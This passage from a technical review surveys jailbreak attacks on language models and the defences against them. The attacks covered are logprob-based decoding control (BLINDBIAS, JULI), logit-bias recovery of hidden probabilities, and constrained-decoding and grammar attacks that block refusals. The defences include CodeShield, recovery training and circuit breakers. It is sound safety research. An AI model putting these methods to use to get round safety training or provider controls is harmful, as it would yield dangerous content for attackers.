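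The public scoring model has the lowest kappa, barely above zero. Both Zhao and colleagues and Wang, Hu and Wagner used it to score weak-to-strong jailbreaking. Their results on that attack differ widely, but the model is too unreliable for us to estimate the size of the gap with much confidence.

### Estimating probabilities from text

BLINDBIAS, which Wang, Li and colleagues presented in *Controlled Decoding Attacks on Black-Box LLMs*, doesn't need log probabilities. The attacker sends the same request and unfinished answer many times and estimates the probabilities of the next token by counting how often each one appears. BiasNet then corrects these estimates, much as in JULI.

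Simple counting causes a problem for rare tokens. Suppose that ten draws from the three-token example produce "I" nine times, "Sure" once and "The" never. The estimate for "The" is zero, its logarithm is minus infinity, and no finite correction can bring it back. BLINDBIAS therefore gives every token a small extra share:

p̂(v) = (c(v) + κ/V) / (K + κ).

Here c(v) is the number of times token v appeared in K draws, V is the size of the vocabulary, and κ (unrelated to Cohen's kappa) is the total weight of the extra shares. With κ = 1, the example gives rough but usable estimates of 0.85, 0.12 and 0.03, against true values of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02.

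Repeating this for every token would be very expensive, so BLINDBIAS does it only where control seems necessary. A separate model on the attacker's computer reads the unfinished answer and estimates whether it has become harmful. If so, the target model continues without correction, eventually in longer stretches. If the answer looks safe or is turning into a refusal, the attack samples again and applies the correction.

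On Gemini 3.5 Flash, this selective approach reduced the average number of calls per answer from 4,000 to 283. The harmfulness grade fell from 3.96 to 3.58 and the Harmful Info Score from 2.81 to 2.27. The attack applied the correction at only 5.25% of positions, or about four tokens in an 80-token answer, mostly at the start, where it always intervenes. This is among the clearest signs from a current hosted model that control over a few tokens largely determines the outcome.

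Wang, Li and colleagues compared BLINDBIAS with four prompt-based jailbreaks on AdvBench, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench (440 requests in 44 categories). They used four targets and two grades, and BLINDBIAS had the highest average in 20 of the 24 comparisons. The table shows its Harmful Info Score, followed by that of the best prompt-based attack.

| Target | AdvBench | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
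| GLM-5 | 2.88 / 2.82 | 2.74 / 2.39 | 2.50 / 2.71 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.27 / 1.80 | 2.39 / 1.68 | 2.30 / 1.11 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.16 / 1.95 | 1.97 / 2.12 | 2.15 / 1.97 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.49 / 2.35 | 2.54 / 2.50 | 2.47 / 2.35 |

BLINDBIAS's 20 wins make its advantage look more consistent than it is. Eleven of them, counting both grades, were by less than 0.2 points. On Kimi K2.5, the averages for three of the four rival attacks are all multiples of 0.05, as would be expected if each attack had about 20 answers. An average over so few answers can easily be off by more than those winning margins. BLINDBIAS won clearly throughout only on Gemini 3.5 Flash.

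Gemini 3.5 Flash also judged every answer in the study. This could bias the comparison between BLINDBIAS and the rival attacks on Gemini in either direction, even though the same judge graded them all, because a model may rate its own text differently from other text and the attacks leave different amounts of Gemini's ordinary style in the answers. An independent judge, or a sample of human grades, would have made the strongest result easier to trust.

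BLINDBIAS's answers were also limited to 80 tokens, about 60 English words, which is enough to begin an explanation but seldom to finish one. LINT's targets wrote about that much between interventions, so the test doesn't show how often BLINDBIAS would have to intervene in a full-length answer.

The researchers rejected any output that included hidden reasoning, because a model that reasons before it answers doesn't reveal its next token directly. The results therefore don't cover models whose reasoning can't be turned off.

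Three of the four targets, GLM-5, Qwen3-32B and Kimi K2.5, are open-weight models that the researchers reached through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. An attacker with enough hardware could download these models and read the probabilities directly. JULI and BLINDBIAS together tested three models that are available only from their developer, all versions of Gemini.

### Recovering hidden probabilities through logit bias

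A short list of log probabilities used to conceal less than it appeared to. If a service also offered logit bias, a user could add a large bias B to an unlisted token i, which pushed it into the list, and compare it with a token R that was there already. Both log probabilities contain the same normalising term, which cancels:

z(i) − z(R) = y(i) − y(R) − B,

where z is an original logit and y a log probability returned after the bias. Suppose that a service lists only the top two tokens in the three-token example, "I" and "Sure". Adding 10 to "The" puts it first with a log probability of −0.003, while "I" drops to −6.003. The difference is 6, and subtracting the bias of 10 leaves −4. The logit of "The" is therefore 4 below that of "I", as it should be with logits of 1 and 5.

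Finlayson's *Obtaining logprobs from an LLM API* describes such methods for recovering the whole list. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used one to copy part of a model in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). A language model computes its logits by multiplying a much shorter list of internal values by a fixed matrix, its last layer. With enough complete sets of logits, an outsider can work out the length of that shorter list and then the matrix, up to a transformation that doesn't affect the outputs. The researchers recovered the last layers of two old OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. With OpenAI's permission, they also found the length of GPT-3.5 Turbo's internal list.

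The method recovered four logits per call in its basic form. At that rate, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would take about 25,000 calls for a single position, which is practical for someone copying a layer but not for a jailbreaker who needs new logits after every token. A jailbreaker could have limited the search to a few hundred plausible tokens, about as many as LINT needed. With enough calls, logit bias could therefore give an attacker who sees only a few log probabilities close to full access to the logits.

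OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues reported the problem. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the original poster noticed that from 3 March 2024 logit bias still influenced which token the model produced but no longer altered the returned log probabilities. In another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, one participant linked the change to the model-stealing paper and another dated it to about 4 March. In the example, a bias of 10 on "The" would now make the model write "The", but the service would still list "I" and "Sure" with their original values.

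The change slowed recovery but did not prevent it. A user can raise the bias on a token until the model starts to choose it. "Sure" overtakes "I" at a bias of 3, so the log probability of "Sure" must be 3 below that of "I", which is −0.07, giving −3.07. Halving the range of possible biases with each call narrows it from 0 to 100 down to a width of 0.01 in about 14 calls. Carlini and colleagues had already developed more efficient versions, the best of which needed 3.7 calls per logit instead of 0.25. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) still described OpenAI's interface as vulnerable to the halving method.

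### What providers offer on their newest models

Since 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic have withdrawn more of these controls, usually when a new model came out.

| Date | Models | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI | No more log probabilities for text that the user supplied |
| March 2024 | OpenAI | Logit bias stops affecting the returned log probabilities |
| From 2024 | OpenAI's reasoning models | Log probabilities generally unavailable |
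| By April 2026 | Claude 4.6 and later | Prefills rejected |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | No log probabilities, custom temperature or custom top-p |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | No option to force the use of a tool |

OpenAI's general reference page still lists log probabilities and logit bias, but OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, doesn't support log probabilities or any custom temperature or top-p. It gives no reason and doesn't mention logit bias. The November 2026 entries for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol don't mention any of these settings. Astra also doesn't let users switch off reasoning, so BLINDBIAS as tested couldn't run on it even if OpenAI accepted prefills.

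Details about earlier models come mainly from developers' tests. According to a reply in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, OpenAI has not offered log probabilities on its reasoning models since the first one, o1-preview. An error message quoted in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* gives the same rule for the GPT-5 series, although GPT-5.1 seems to have been an exception. GPT-5's chat version, which doesn't reason, accepted logit bias but not log probabilities in a test posted in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*. These are users' observations of a service that changes often, so they are weaker evidence than the official entry for Astra.

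Anthropic has banned prefills since Claude 4.6, including on other companies' cloud platforms, according to Agno's release note for its software framework, *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). A Databricks customer, cormierjohn, reported in *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message* that prefills were also rejected with Claude Opus 4.7. On Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also no longer lets developers require the model to call a tool (an outside function) instead of replying in words.

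According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, the service also checks whether anything before a block of the model's reasoning has changed since the model wrote that block. For accounts created since 31 August 2026, it rejects altered conversations by default. This adds to the ban on prefills by making it harder to combine the model's real reasoning with a rewritten history.

Google's Gemini 2.5 returned five log probabilities per position when Wang, Hu and Wagner attacked it. Wang, Li and colleagues attacked Gemini 3.5 Flash through Google's own interface by supplying partial answers, so that model must have accepted prefills. The hosts behind OpenRouter also accepted prefills for the three open-weight targets.

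Model theft is the documented reason for the changes of March 2024, but it is unclear whether jailbreaks influenced the later ones. Providers also had other reasons to withhold log probabilities, which can expose private text. Nazir and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct hidden prompts from the target model's log probabilities over many tokens. On one set of programming prompts given to Llama 2, it recovered 60% word for word, compared with 17% for the best earlier method. It was less successful with the newer Llama 3. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that even the 20 highest scores could reveal, with better than chance accuracy, attributes that a query hadn't asked about.

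### What each restriction stops and what it costs

If a hosted model doesn't return log probabilities, attackers can't use JULI but can fall back on BLINDBIAS, which estimates them by sampling. Wang, Li and colleagues measured the difference on Qwen3-32B. BLINDBIAS had a Harmful Info Score of 3.08 with the real log probabilities and 2.16 with the estimates, which is about 30% lower, and sampling also took many more calls. When the researchers filled the gaps in the sampled counts with predictions from a small open-weight model in the same family, the score rose to 2.83. Small models from other families helped much less or not at all. Withholding log probabilities therefore protects a model better if its developer hasn't also released the weights of a small model from the same family.

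Developers use log probabilities to judge how confident a model is. One developer lost these confidence scores on moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini and asked for a substitute (*Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*). Another wanted the probabilities of a few fixed labels, such as "Arts" and "Sports", to classify headlines (*Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens*). Logit bias could once bring such labels into the list of top tokens, and one developer had been relying on this (*Logit_bias does not work now*).

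When a provider stops returning probabilities, outside researchers lose a means of checking on it. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) showed that the pattern in a model's logits works as a signature, which lets customers detect when a provider has changed a model without telling them, and lets auditors examine a model without seeing its parameters. The paper concludes that these benefits outweigh the harm to providers and that the findings don't require a change in what services offer. It appeared before JULI and considered leaks of proprietary information, so it didn't weigh the risk of jailbreaks. But its point about audits also applies to safety. Wang, Hu and Wagner could measure how many harmful tokens rank among Gemini's top five only because Google returned those five. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat that measurement on GPT-6 Astra through the public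 interface.

Removing logit bias would stop attackers from recovering hidden probabilities through binary search, and it would prevent users from banning refusal words. Carlini and colleagues note that developers also use the setting to keep output within required limits and to imitate fine-tuning, which is closely related to weak-to-strong steering. As a compromise, they suggest letting users block tokens but not promote them. This would defeat their model-stealing attack, but not a jailbreak that works by blocking refusal tokens. JailMine could jailbreak Llama 3 8B this way even without a forced opening.

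Logit bias alone is a clumsy way to force an answer because the same bias applies at every position. A bias of 100 on "Sure" would produce "Sure" repeatedly. Carlini and colleagues used this behavior to read probabilities at several positions from one call. To force different tokens in turn, an attacker must request one token at a time and send back the answer so far, which again requires prefill.

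Refusing prefills blocks more attacks than any of the other restrictions. JULI and BLINDBIAS must both return a chosen token to the model after every intervention, which they can't do without prefills. The ban also stops the plain affirmative prefill, which raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's Harmful Info Score from 0.06 to 1.21 without any network. A user can still ask in the prompt for an answer that begins with "Sure", but the model can ignore the request.

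Fixing the temperature and top-p has a narrower effect. It stops users from raising them until the model produces an unlikely opening, although users can still sample many answers at the default settings. Carlini and colleagues note that adjustable temperature and top-k can also leak information about the logits. Fixed settings are a drawback for people who want repeatable output, since they usually set the temperature to 0.

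These restrictions make it harder for users to exploit a model's tendency to continue a harmful answer once it has begun, but they don't reduce that tendency, and they also prevent outsiders from measuring it. Qi and colleagues measured the depth of safety training by supplying harmful openings of different lengths. Researchers without special access can no longer run that test on current Claude models, so only Anthropic, or someone it gives access, can check whether the tendency has weakened or has only become harder to exploit.

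Developers who used prefills to set the answer's format had to rewrite working software. Agno responded by adding a user message whenever a conversation ended with the model's turn. This avoids the error but doesn't restore control over how the answer begins. Anthropic recommends structured outputs instead, where the developer supplies a format and the service makes the answer conform to it.

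## Output formats and grammars that rule out a refusal

A service that rejects prefills may still let a user dictate part of an answer by specifying its format. Providers usually enforce formats with constrained decoding, which can block the opening words of a refusal.

### How a format blocks a refusal

A developer can describe a format in the prompt, but even strong models make mistakes with complicated formats. Constrained decoding guarantees the right format by construction, as *Think Inside the JSON* (2025) explains. At each position, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid text and changes the logits of all the others:

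z′(i) = z(i) if token i is allowed, and −∞ if it is not.

As in top-k sampling, the blocked tokens then have no probability and the allowed ones share all of it.

Suppose a program asks a model whether it will rain in Paris on a date ten years from now, and the answer field accepts only "yes" or "no". The model's logits are 5 for "I", which begins "I can't know that", 2 for "no" and 1 for "yes". Without the format, the probabilities are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. The format blocks "I", which leaves "no" with 0.73 and "yes" with 0.27. The odds between these two tokens stay the same, but their combined probability rises from 6% to 100%. The program receives "no", with no sign that the model would almost certainly have declined to answer.

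If the format requires the field to close after "no", the model can't add a refusal. It can't stop early either, because the format blocks the end-of-sequence token until the text is complete.

Some output formats still allow a refusal. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) describes JSON Schema as a language for specifying the structure of JSON data. A schema can restrict a field to a few values or leave it open to any text, including "I can't help with that". A format with an open field may still make a refusal unlikely if it also fixes the text before that field.

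### Requests hidden in the format

*When Grammar Guides the Attack* (Zhang, Zhao et al., ACM CCS 2026) presents the Constrained Decoding Attack, which exploits this possibility. The paper assigns the prompt to a "data plane" and the format specification to a "control plane". The model responds to the prompt, while the format specification determines what it can write. In the attack, the prompt looks harmless and the format carries some or all of the harmful request. Constrained decoding forces the model to write the text that the format dictates, and the model then continues from that text as it would from a prefill.

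According to the project page, a malicious tool or compromised software could supply the format instead of the user.

The first version of *Output Constraints as Attack Surface* (2025) reported an average success rate of 96.2% with a single query to the target, across eight models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. That attack also used partial answers from a weakly aligned model to influence a better-protected one. The final version covers 13 models and includes this step only as a case study. Its main results come from two other variants, an open one that states the harmful request in the format specification and a concealed one that disguises it.

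The table shows the final version's success rates in percent, averaged over five collections of harmful requests.

| Model | No attack | Open variant | Concealed variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.2 | 99.2 | 99.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.3 | 98.1 | 86.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.2 | 90.1 | 95.4 |
| GPT-5 | – | – | 94.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 99.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | – | – | 97.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | – | – | 94.7 |

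The other six models were DeepSeek V3 and five smaller open-weight models from 2024. On AdvBench, the open variant succeeded on at least 95.8% of requests with each of the nine models tested. Its success rate on Llama 3.1 8B stayed between 97.9% and 99.4% across two programs for running models and two for enforcing grammars, so the weakness doesn't come from a fault in one piece of software.

These rates are more informative than a count of answers without refusal phrases, because the judge, GPT-4o, had to find specific harmful content. But the paper doesn't report rates without an attack for the four models at the bottom of the table, so it is unclear how much the attack raised their rates. The older models already complied with 26% to 46% of the HarmBench requests when asked directly.

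All four models reason before they answer. The Constrained Decoding Attack only needs the service to accept an output format, whereas BLINDBIAS has to observe the next token directly. The researchers left out Claude because Anthropic's interface didn't offer this kind of constrained decoding at the time. Anthropic now recommends structured outputs, so that reason may no longer apply.

The concealed variant also needs a somewhat capable target model. On the first 50 AdvBench requests, it succeeded against Llama 3 8B only 24% of the time, compared with 84% for the open variant. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the small model's limited reasoning, not to better safety training.

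A case study with one request on Phi-3.5-MoE, an open-weight Microsoft model, suggests that an unfamiliar format weakens refusals even when it doesn't forbid them. After an ordinary affirmative prefill, the model's most likely continuation was still a refusal, with probability 0.96. When the researchers put a similar opening inside JSON, that probability fell to 0.5. Under the open variant, direct refusals disappeared, but the model was still likely to continue with safe text, so blocking a refusal doesn't always produce a harmful answer.

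Circuit breakers, the training defence that weak-to-strong jailbreaking failed to overcome, gave partial protection. On the same 50 requests, they cut the open variant's success rate on Llama 3 8B from 84% to 32%, and that of AutoDAN-Turbo, a prompt-based jailbreak, from 82% to 6%. Combining the two attacks raised the success rate against circuit breakers to 78%. The researchers suggest that the altered prompt kept the defence from detecting that the request was harmful, while the format made the model continue.

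Two copies of the final paper differ on how this defence affects ordinary users. The copy on the project page reports that, under a very demanding format, the defended model could produce long stretches of meaningless filler with the right structure. The latest copy reports no measurable loss on 200 formats from *JSONSchemaBench*, where the defended and original models produced valid output at rates within two percentage points of each other. These similar rates are weak evidence that the answers stayed useful, because the decoder enforces validity whatever the content.

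### An ordinary programming grammar

In the CodeSpear attack of June 2026, Zhang, Lu and Li openly asked models for malicious programs and required the answers to be valid Python (*Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, 2026). They used a standard grammar of the kind developers use to prevent syntax errors.

Their explanation is that safety training teaches models to refuse in natural language. If R is the set of refusals a model has learned and L(G) is the set of all texts that the grammar G accepts, then

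R ∩ L(G) = ∅,

which means that no text belongs to both sets. "I can't write that program" isn't valid Python, so the grammar blocks it and the model has to write code. According to Zhang, Lu and Li, safety training hasn't taught it what a safe answer looks like there.

The equation is a simplification. A model could still write the same refusal in a Python comment, or write a program that does nothing. The grammar blocks only the usual form of refusal, and a model may or may not have learned to use the others.

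The researchers tested ten models on 502 requests for malicious code from two collections, RMCBench and MalwareBench. They measured an attack success rate, which counts answers with harmful content, and a malicious rate, which counts programs that do what the request asked for. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged both. On a sample of 100, human judgments agreed with it 87% of the time on attack success and 85% on maliciousness. The table gives percentages averaged over the two collections.

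| Model | Success rate, no grammar | Success rate, Python grammar | Malicious rate, no grammar | Malicious rate, Python grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 28 | 83 | 22 | 54 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 61 | 92 | 43 | 69 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72 | 84 | 44 | 55 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 59 | 83 | 40 | 61 |
| Llama 3 8B | 54 | 67 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-5 | 32 | 53 | 15 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini | 25 | 53 | 14 | 30 |
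| GPT-OSS-120B | 13 | 65 | 7 | 27 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 20 | 82 | 8 | 45 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 20 | 83 | 10 | 50 |

The researchers ran the first five models themselves and reached the other five through hosted services. The average success rate rose from 54.9% to 81.8% in the first group and from 22.0% to 67.4% in the second. The increase was larger for the hosted models, partly because they refused more often to begin with.

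The malicious rate is a better measure of practical harm than the success rate, and it is much lower. For the hosted models, it rose from 11.0% to 36.6%, so only about half of the answers that counted as successes did what the request asked. For Llama 3 8B, it fell slightly even though the success rate rose. The judge didn't run the programs, so these figures don't show how many would work.

Grammars for C++ and Java also raised the success rate on Qwen2.5-Coder 7B above 70%, so the effect doesn't depend on Python. A rival attack that builds a special grammar for each request averaged only 28% on the hosted models, but this may not be a fair test of tailored grammars. According to Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, that attack needs a feature that its stated grammar software doesn't support.

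GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini resisted the attack better than the other hosted models because they often answered with a Python statement that does nothing. Changing the grammar to exclude that statement raised the attack's success rate on GPT-5 from 55.5% to 70.3% on RMCBench. A defence that always uses the same harmless code can fail when the grammar excludes that code.

### Training a model to write harmless code

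Zhang, Lu and Li propose a defence called CodeShield, which trains a model to respond to malicious requests with varied, harmless code whenever it can't refuse in words. This "honeypot code", as they call it, comes from a large collection of ordinary programs and is unrelated to the request.

The training uses direct preference optimization, a common method that compares a preferred answer with a rejected one. For each pair, it minimizes

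loss = −log σ( s(preferred) − s(rejected) ), where s(y) = β · log [ P_new(y) / P_old(y) ].

Here P_old is the probability of an answer y before training, P_new is its probability under the model in training, β sets the scale, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. CodeShield uses pairs of two kinds, which prefer a refusal to harmless code and harmless code to harmful code. Together they produce the order

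refusal > harmless code > harmful code.

Suppose a model has only three possible answers, each a single token. The invented probabilities below show why ordinary refusal training may not help.

| Training | Refusal | Harmless code | Harmful code | Harmful share after the grammar blocks refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.049 | 98% |
| More refusal training | 0.999 | 0.00002 | 0.00098 | 98% |
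| CodeShield | 0.95 | 0.049 | 0.001 | 2% |

In this example, more refusal training makes harmful and harmless code each 50 times less likely, so the odds between them stay the same. When the grammar blocks the refusal, the softmax rescales the remaining probabilities, and harmful code is as likely as it was under the grammar before the extra training. CodeShield does change the odds between harmful and harmless code.

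To test this, the researchers trained three models on 2,000 malicious requests, each paired with five pieces of honeypot code. For comparison, they trained the same models to prefer refusals over harmful code, without honeypot code. The table gives the attack success rate in percent, averaged over the same two collections.

| Model | Decoding | Original | Refusal training | CodeShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
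| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Unrestricted | 28.4 | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Python grammar | 83.1 | 77.4 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Unrestricted | 71.9 | 34.3 | 22.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Python grammar | 84.3 | 45.5 | 5.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | Unrestricted | 54.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | Python grammar | 66.7 | 46.6 | 7.9 |

Qwen2.5-Coder 7B fits the researchers' explanation best. Refusal training made it much safer in ordinary use but hardly changed its behaviour under the grammar. The same training substantially reduced the attack's success on the other two models, so safety in natural language carries over to code to some extent. This is plausible because the training also penalizes harmful code directly, which can change how likely the model is to produce it rather than harmless code.

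CodeShield worked well on all three models. Qwen2.5 7B even became safer with the grammar than without it. Without the grammar, it still produced harmful content for more than a fifth of the requests.

The researchers also tested an attacker who knows about the defence. Another language model read each harmless answer and revised the grammar to exclude code of that kind, for up to ten rounds. The success rate stayed between 4.4% and 12.6%, but this counts only the answer from the last round. A real attacker could stop at the first useful answer, so the true risk may be higher.

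The training's effect on ordinary programming varied by model. On two standard sets of programming tasks, the average share solved at the first attempt fell from 68.6% to 66.9% for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and from 53.7% to 46.9% for Llama 3 8B, but rose from 49.3% to 51.5% for Qwen2.5 7B. The training included 40,000 ordinary programming tasks to preserve this ability, which may explain the rise. Zhang, Lu and Li call the losses acceptable, though Llama 3's drop of almost seven points would matter to many developers.

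Honeypot code may also confuse legitimate users. If the model misclassifies a harmless request as malicious, the developer receives valid code for an unrelated task instead of an explanation. A program that uses the code automatically might not detect the mismatch.

The three models date from 2024 and have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Zhang, Lu and Li report no test of CodeShield on a leading hosted model. The defence also covers only code, so a model trained with it may not have learned what to write when a format requires something else, such as a list of steps or a "yes" or "no".

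### Inspecting the format and leaving room to refuse

A provider can check both the prompt and the format specification for harmful content, which works well against the open variant of the Constrained Decoding Attack. Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies harmful text, reduced the attack's average success rate on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash from 95.8% to 7.9%. On AdvBench, it detected 97.7% of the attacks, while OpenAI's moderation service detected 90.2% and GPT-4o detected 100%. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues claim that the concealed variant largely gets past external checks, even checks of the prompt and the format together.

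The researchers don't report how many legitimate formats the inspection would reject. A provider would need this number because some ordinary formats contain harmful text for good reasons. For example, safety-testing software may put a harmful question and answer into a form for a model to grade.

A provider can't stop CodeSpear by inspecting the format, because the grammar is the same one an honest programmer would use. The provider would have to examine the prompt, which states the malicious request openly, or the finished code. Zhang, Lu and Li left such filters out of their proposed defence because filters slow down a hosted service and people who run a model themselves can remove them.

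Another approach is to make every format allow a refusal. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues suggest exempting certain refusal tokens from the format's restrictions, or adding a special token that the model can always use to mark unsafe content. In the yes-or-no example, if a token meaning "declined" were always available and had the logit of 5 that "I" had, its probability would be 0.94, the same as the refusal's without the format.

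The researchers sketch this idea but have not tested it. Software that expects "yes" or "no" would have to handle a third result, which weakens the guarantee that makes structured outputs useful. An honest developer can already add "cannot answer" to the permitted values, but an attacker who writes the format won't, so the provider would have to enforce the exemption. On an open-weight model, the user could remove the exemption.

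Allowing a refusal also helps only if the model produces one. If a format first makes the model write an affirmative opening, the "declined" token may have a low logit by the time the format allows it. In Qi and colleagues' prefill tests, Llama 2 often went on to comply although it could still have refused. An exemption for refusal tokens would therefore work best on a model trained to refuse partway through an answer.

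Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also propose recording which tokens the format forced and which the model chose freely. A safety check could then tell whether a harmful sentence came from the user's format or from the model. They have not tested this either.

### Disclosure to providers

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues told OpenAI and Google about the Constrained Decoding Attack in early 2025 and published after an embargo. They report no reply from either company. The maintainers of XGrammar, a widely used open-source program for constrained decoding, acknowledged the problem when the researchers told them. The researchers can't see what protections OpenAI or Google has added and warn readers not to assume that any particular service is safe.

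They found that the concealed variant still worked on GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after the disclosure. They didn't report results for the open variant on that model, so OpenAI may have blocked the simpler attack by then. Zhang, Lu and Li don't mention informing any provider about CodeSpear. They share the attack's code only with researchers and have released CodeShield's code in full.

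## Training a model so that its refusal survives manipulation

A provider can check output formats and reject prefills only on its own service. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model also runs the decoder and can switch off these safeguards. Rachidy and colleagues point out that a prompt filter would miss logit manipulation anyway, because the attack starts after the model has read the prompt. Developers also can't recall weights once they are published. A defence for an open-weight model therefore has to be in the weights, where it shapes the scores that the attacker manipulates.

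This training also has to happen before the model is released. Most of the hardened models in this research are retrained copies of models that were already public, and an attacker could use the original instead. The experiments show what a developer might achieve by applying a method before release. Nearly all of them used models from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence about current models.

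### Learning to refuse partway through an answer

Qi and colleagues responded to shallow alignment by training a model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. For a model that should refuse baking questions, such an answer might be "First, weigh the flour. I can't help with baking." Each example contains a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. Training minimizes

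α · average of [ −log p(r | x, first k tokens of h) ] + (1 − α) · average of [ −log p(y′ | x′) ].

The first part makes the refusal more likely after k tokens of the harmful answer, where k is zero in half the cases and a random number from 1 to 100 in the rest. The second part preserves ordinary behaviour by training the model to repeat its original answers y′ to harmless instructions x′. With α at 0.2, the second part is weighted more heavily.

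The researchers applied this recovery training to the 7B chat version of Llama 2, using only 256 harmful examples. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Attack | Test set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | HEx-PHI | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | HEx-PHI | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Changed sampling settings | HEx-PHI | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Changed sampling settings | MaliciousInstruct | 84.3 | 1.0 |
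| GCG | HEx-PHI | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| GCG | AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |

Prefills, which the training imitates, almost stopped working. GCG, which searches for an adversarial prompt, lost less of its effectiveness. The model's performance in ordinary use dropped slightly, with its win rate against an older OpenAI model, as scored by a judge, falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. Further training on harmful examples could still undo the protection, though often less successfully than on the original model.

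None of these attacks blocks the tokens a model uses to refuse. If recovery training only moves probability from harmful tokens to refusal tokens, an attacker who blocks the refusal tokens makes the harmful ones likely again, as happened with Qwen2.5-Coder 7B when a Python grammar constrained its output.

Rachidy and colleagues tested this with LogitsTrap, an attack that forces an affirmative opening and suppresses refusal words throughout the answer. It succeeded on 92.6% of AdvBench requests with the original Llama 2 and still succeeded on 59.4% after recovery training. The training may have helped because it also taught the model some harmless continuations that the attack didn't block.

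The hardening gave no protection against JULI, which corrects the model's scores at every token. Wang, Hu and Wagner report that a short affirmative prefill had a Harmful Info Score of 1.74 out of 5 on the original model and 0.00 on the hardened one, while JULI scored 3.50 on the original and 3.98 on the hardened one. JULI's increase may be due to chance. A developer who tested only with prefills would have concluded that the defence was perfect.

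In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, staged training suppressed unsafe tokens well into an answer and made the models more resistant to prefills. The amount of suppression can't be used to predict how the models would behave if an attacker blocked refusals. The probability taken from unsafe tokens may have shifted to refusals such as "I can't" or to harmless advice, and only the harmless advice would still be available after the attacker blocked refusals.

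### Making harmful answers less likely

Zhao and colleagues trained directly against harmful answers. Ordinary training lowers the loss −log p(h | x), which makes the answer h more likely. They applied gradient ascent, which moves the model's parameters θ the other way:

θ ← θ + η · ∇ [ −log p(h | x) ],

where η is the size of a step and ∇ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. They ran 100 steps on the 13B chat version of Llama 2, using 200 harmful requests with their answers. Each step makes those answers less likely without specifying what the model should write instead. The loss can also rise without limit, so a longer run might damage the model.

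This brief training reduced the success rate of attacks that change sampling settings by 20 to 40 percentage points. It reduced the success rate of weak-to-strong jailbreaking by only 5 to 10 points, and that attack still succeeded on about nine requests in ten.

The worked example for weak-to-strong jailbreaking suggests that this is because an attacker who steers the model can cancel the defence by increasing the attack's strength, while one who samples can only draw more often. In the example, the large model begins with "Sure" 5% of the time, and at least one of ten draws does so 40% of the time. If the defence, gradient ascent, cuts the odds of "Sure" to a tenth, the chance over ten draws falls to 5%. Weak-to-strong jailbreaking multiplies those reduced odds by 171, which still gives "Sure" a probability of 0.47. Raising α, the attack's strength, from 1 to 1.5 brings the probability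 to 0.92.

Zhao and colleagues found little loss of ability. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, fell from 32.2% to 31.5% with one worked example in the prompt and stayed at 35.0% with three. They describe a drop of 0.04 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, as almost no effect, but if the scale runs from 0 to 1, that is a less negligible four percentage points. Neither test measures whether the model refuses harmless requests more often.

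### Disrupting the processing behind a harmful answer

Circuit breakers work on the values that a model computes internally, before it produces any scores. At each layer, the model represents the text so far as a vector, a long list of numbers. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, train a copy of the model to represent harmful text in a way that has nothing in common with the original representation. The loss is

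L = c₁ · max(0, cos(u, u′)) + c₂ · ‖v − v′‖.

Here u is the original model's vector for a harmful text and u′ is the copy's vector for the same text. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If u is (3, 4), a u′ of (4, 3) gives 0.96, and a u′ of (4, −3) gives 0, which satisfies this part of the loss. The vectors v and v′ represent an ordinary text in the two models, and the second part of the loss keeps them close. Training starts with all the weight on the first part, disruption, and ends with equal weight on both.

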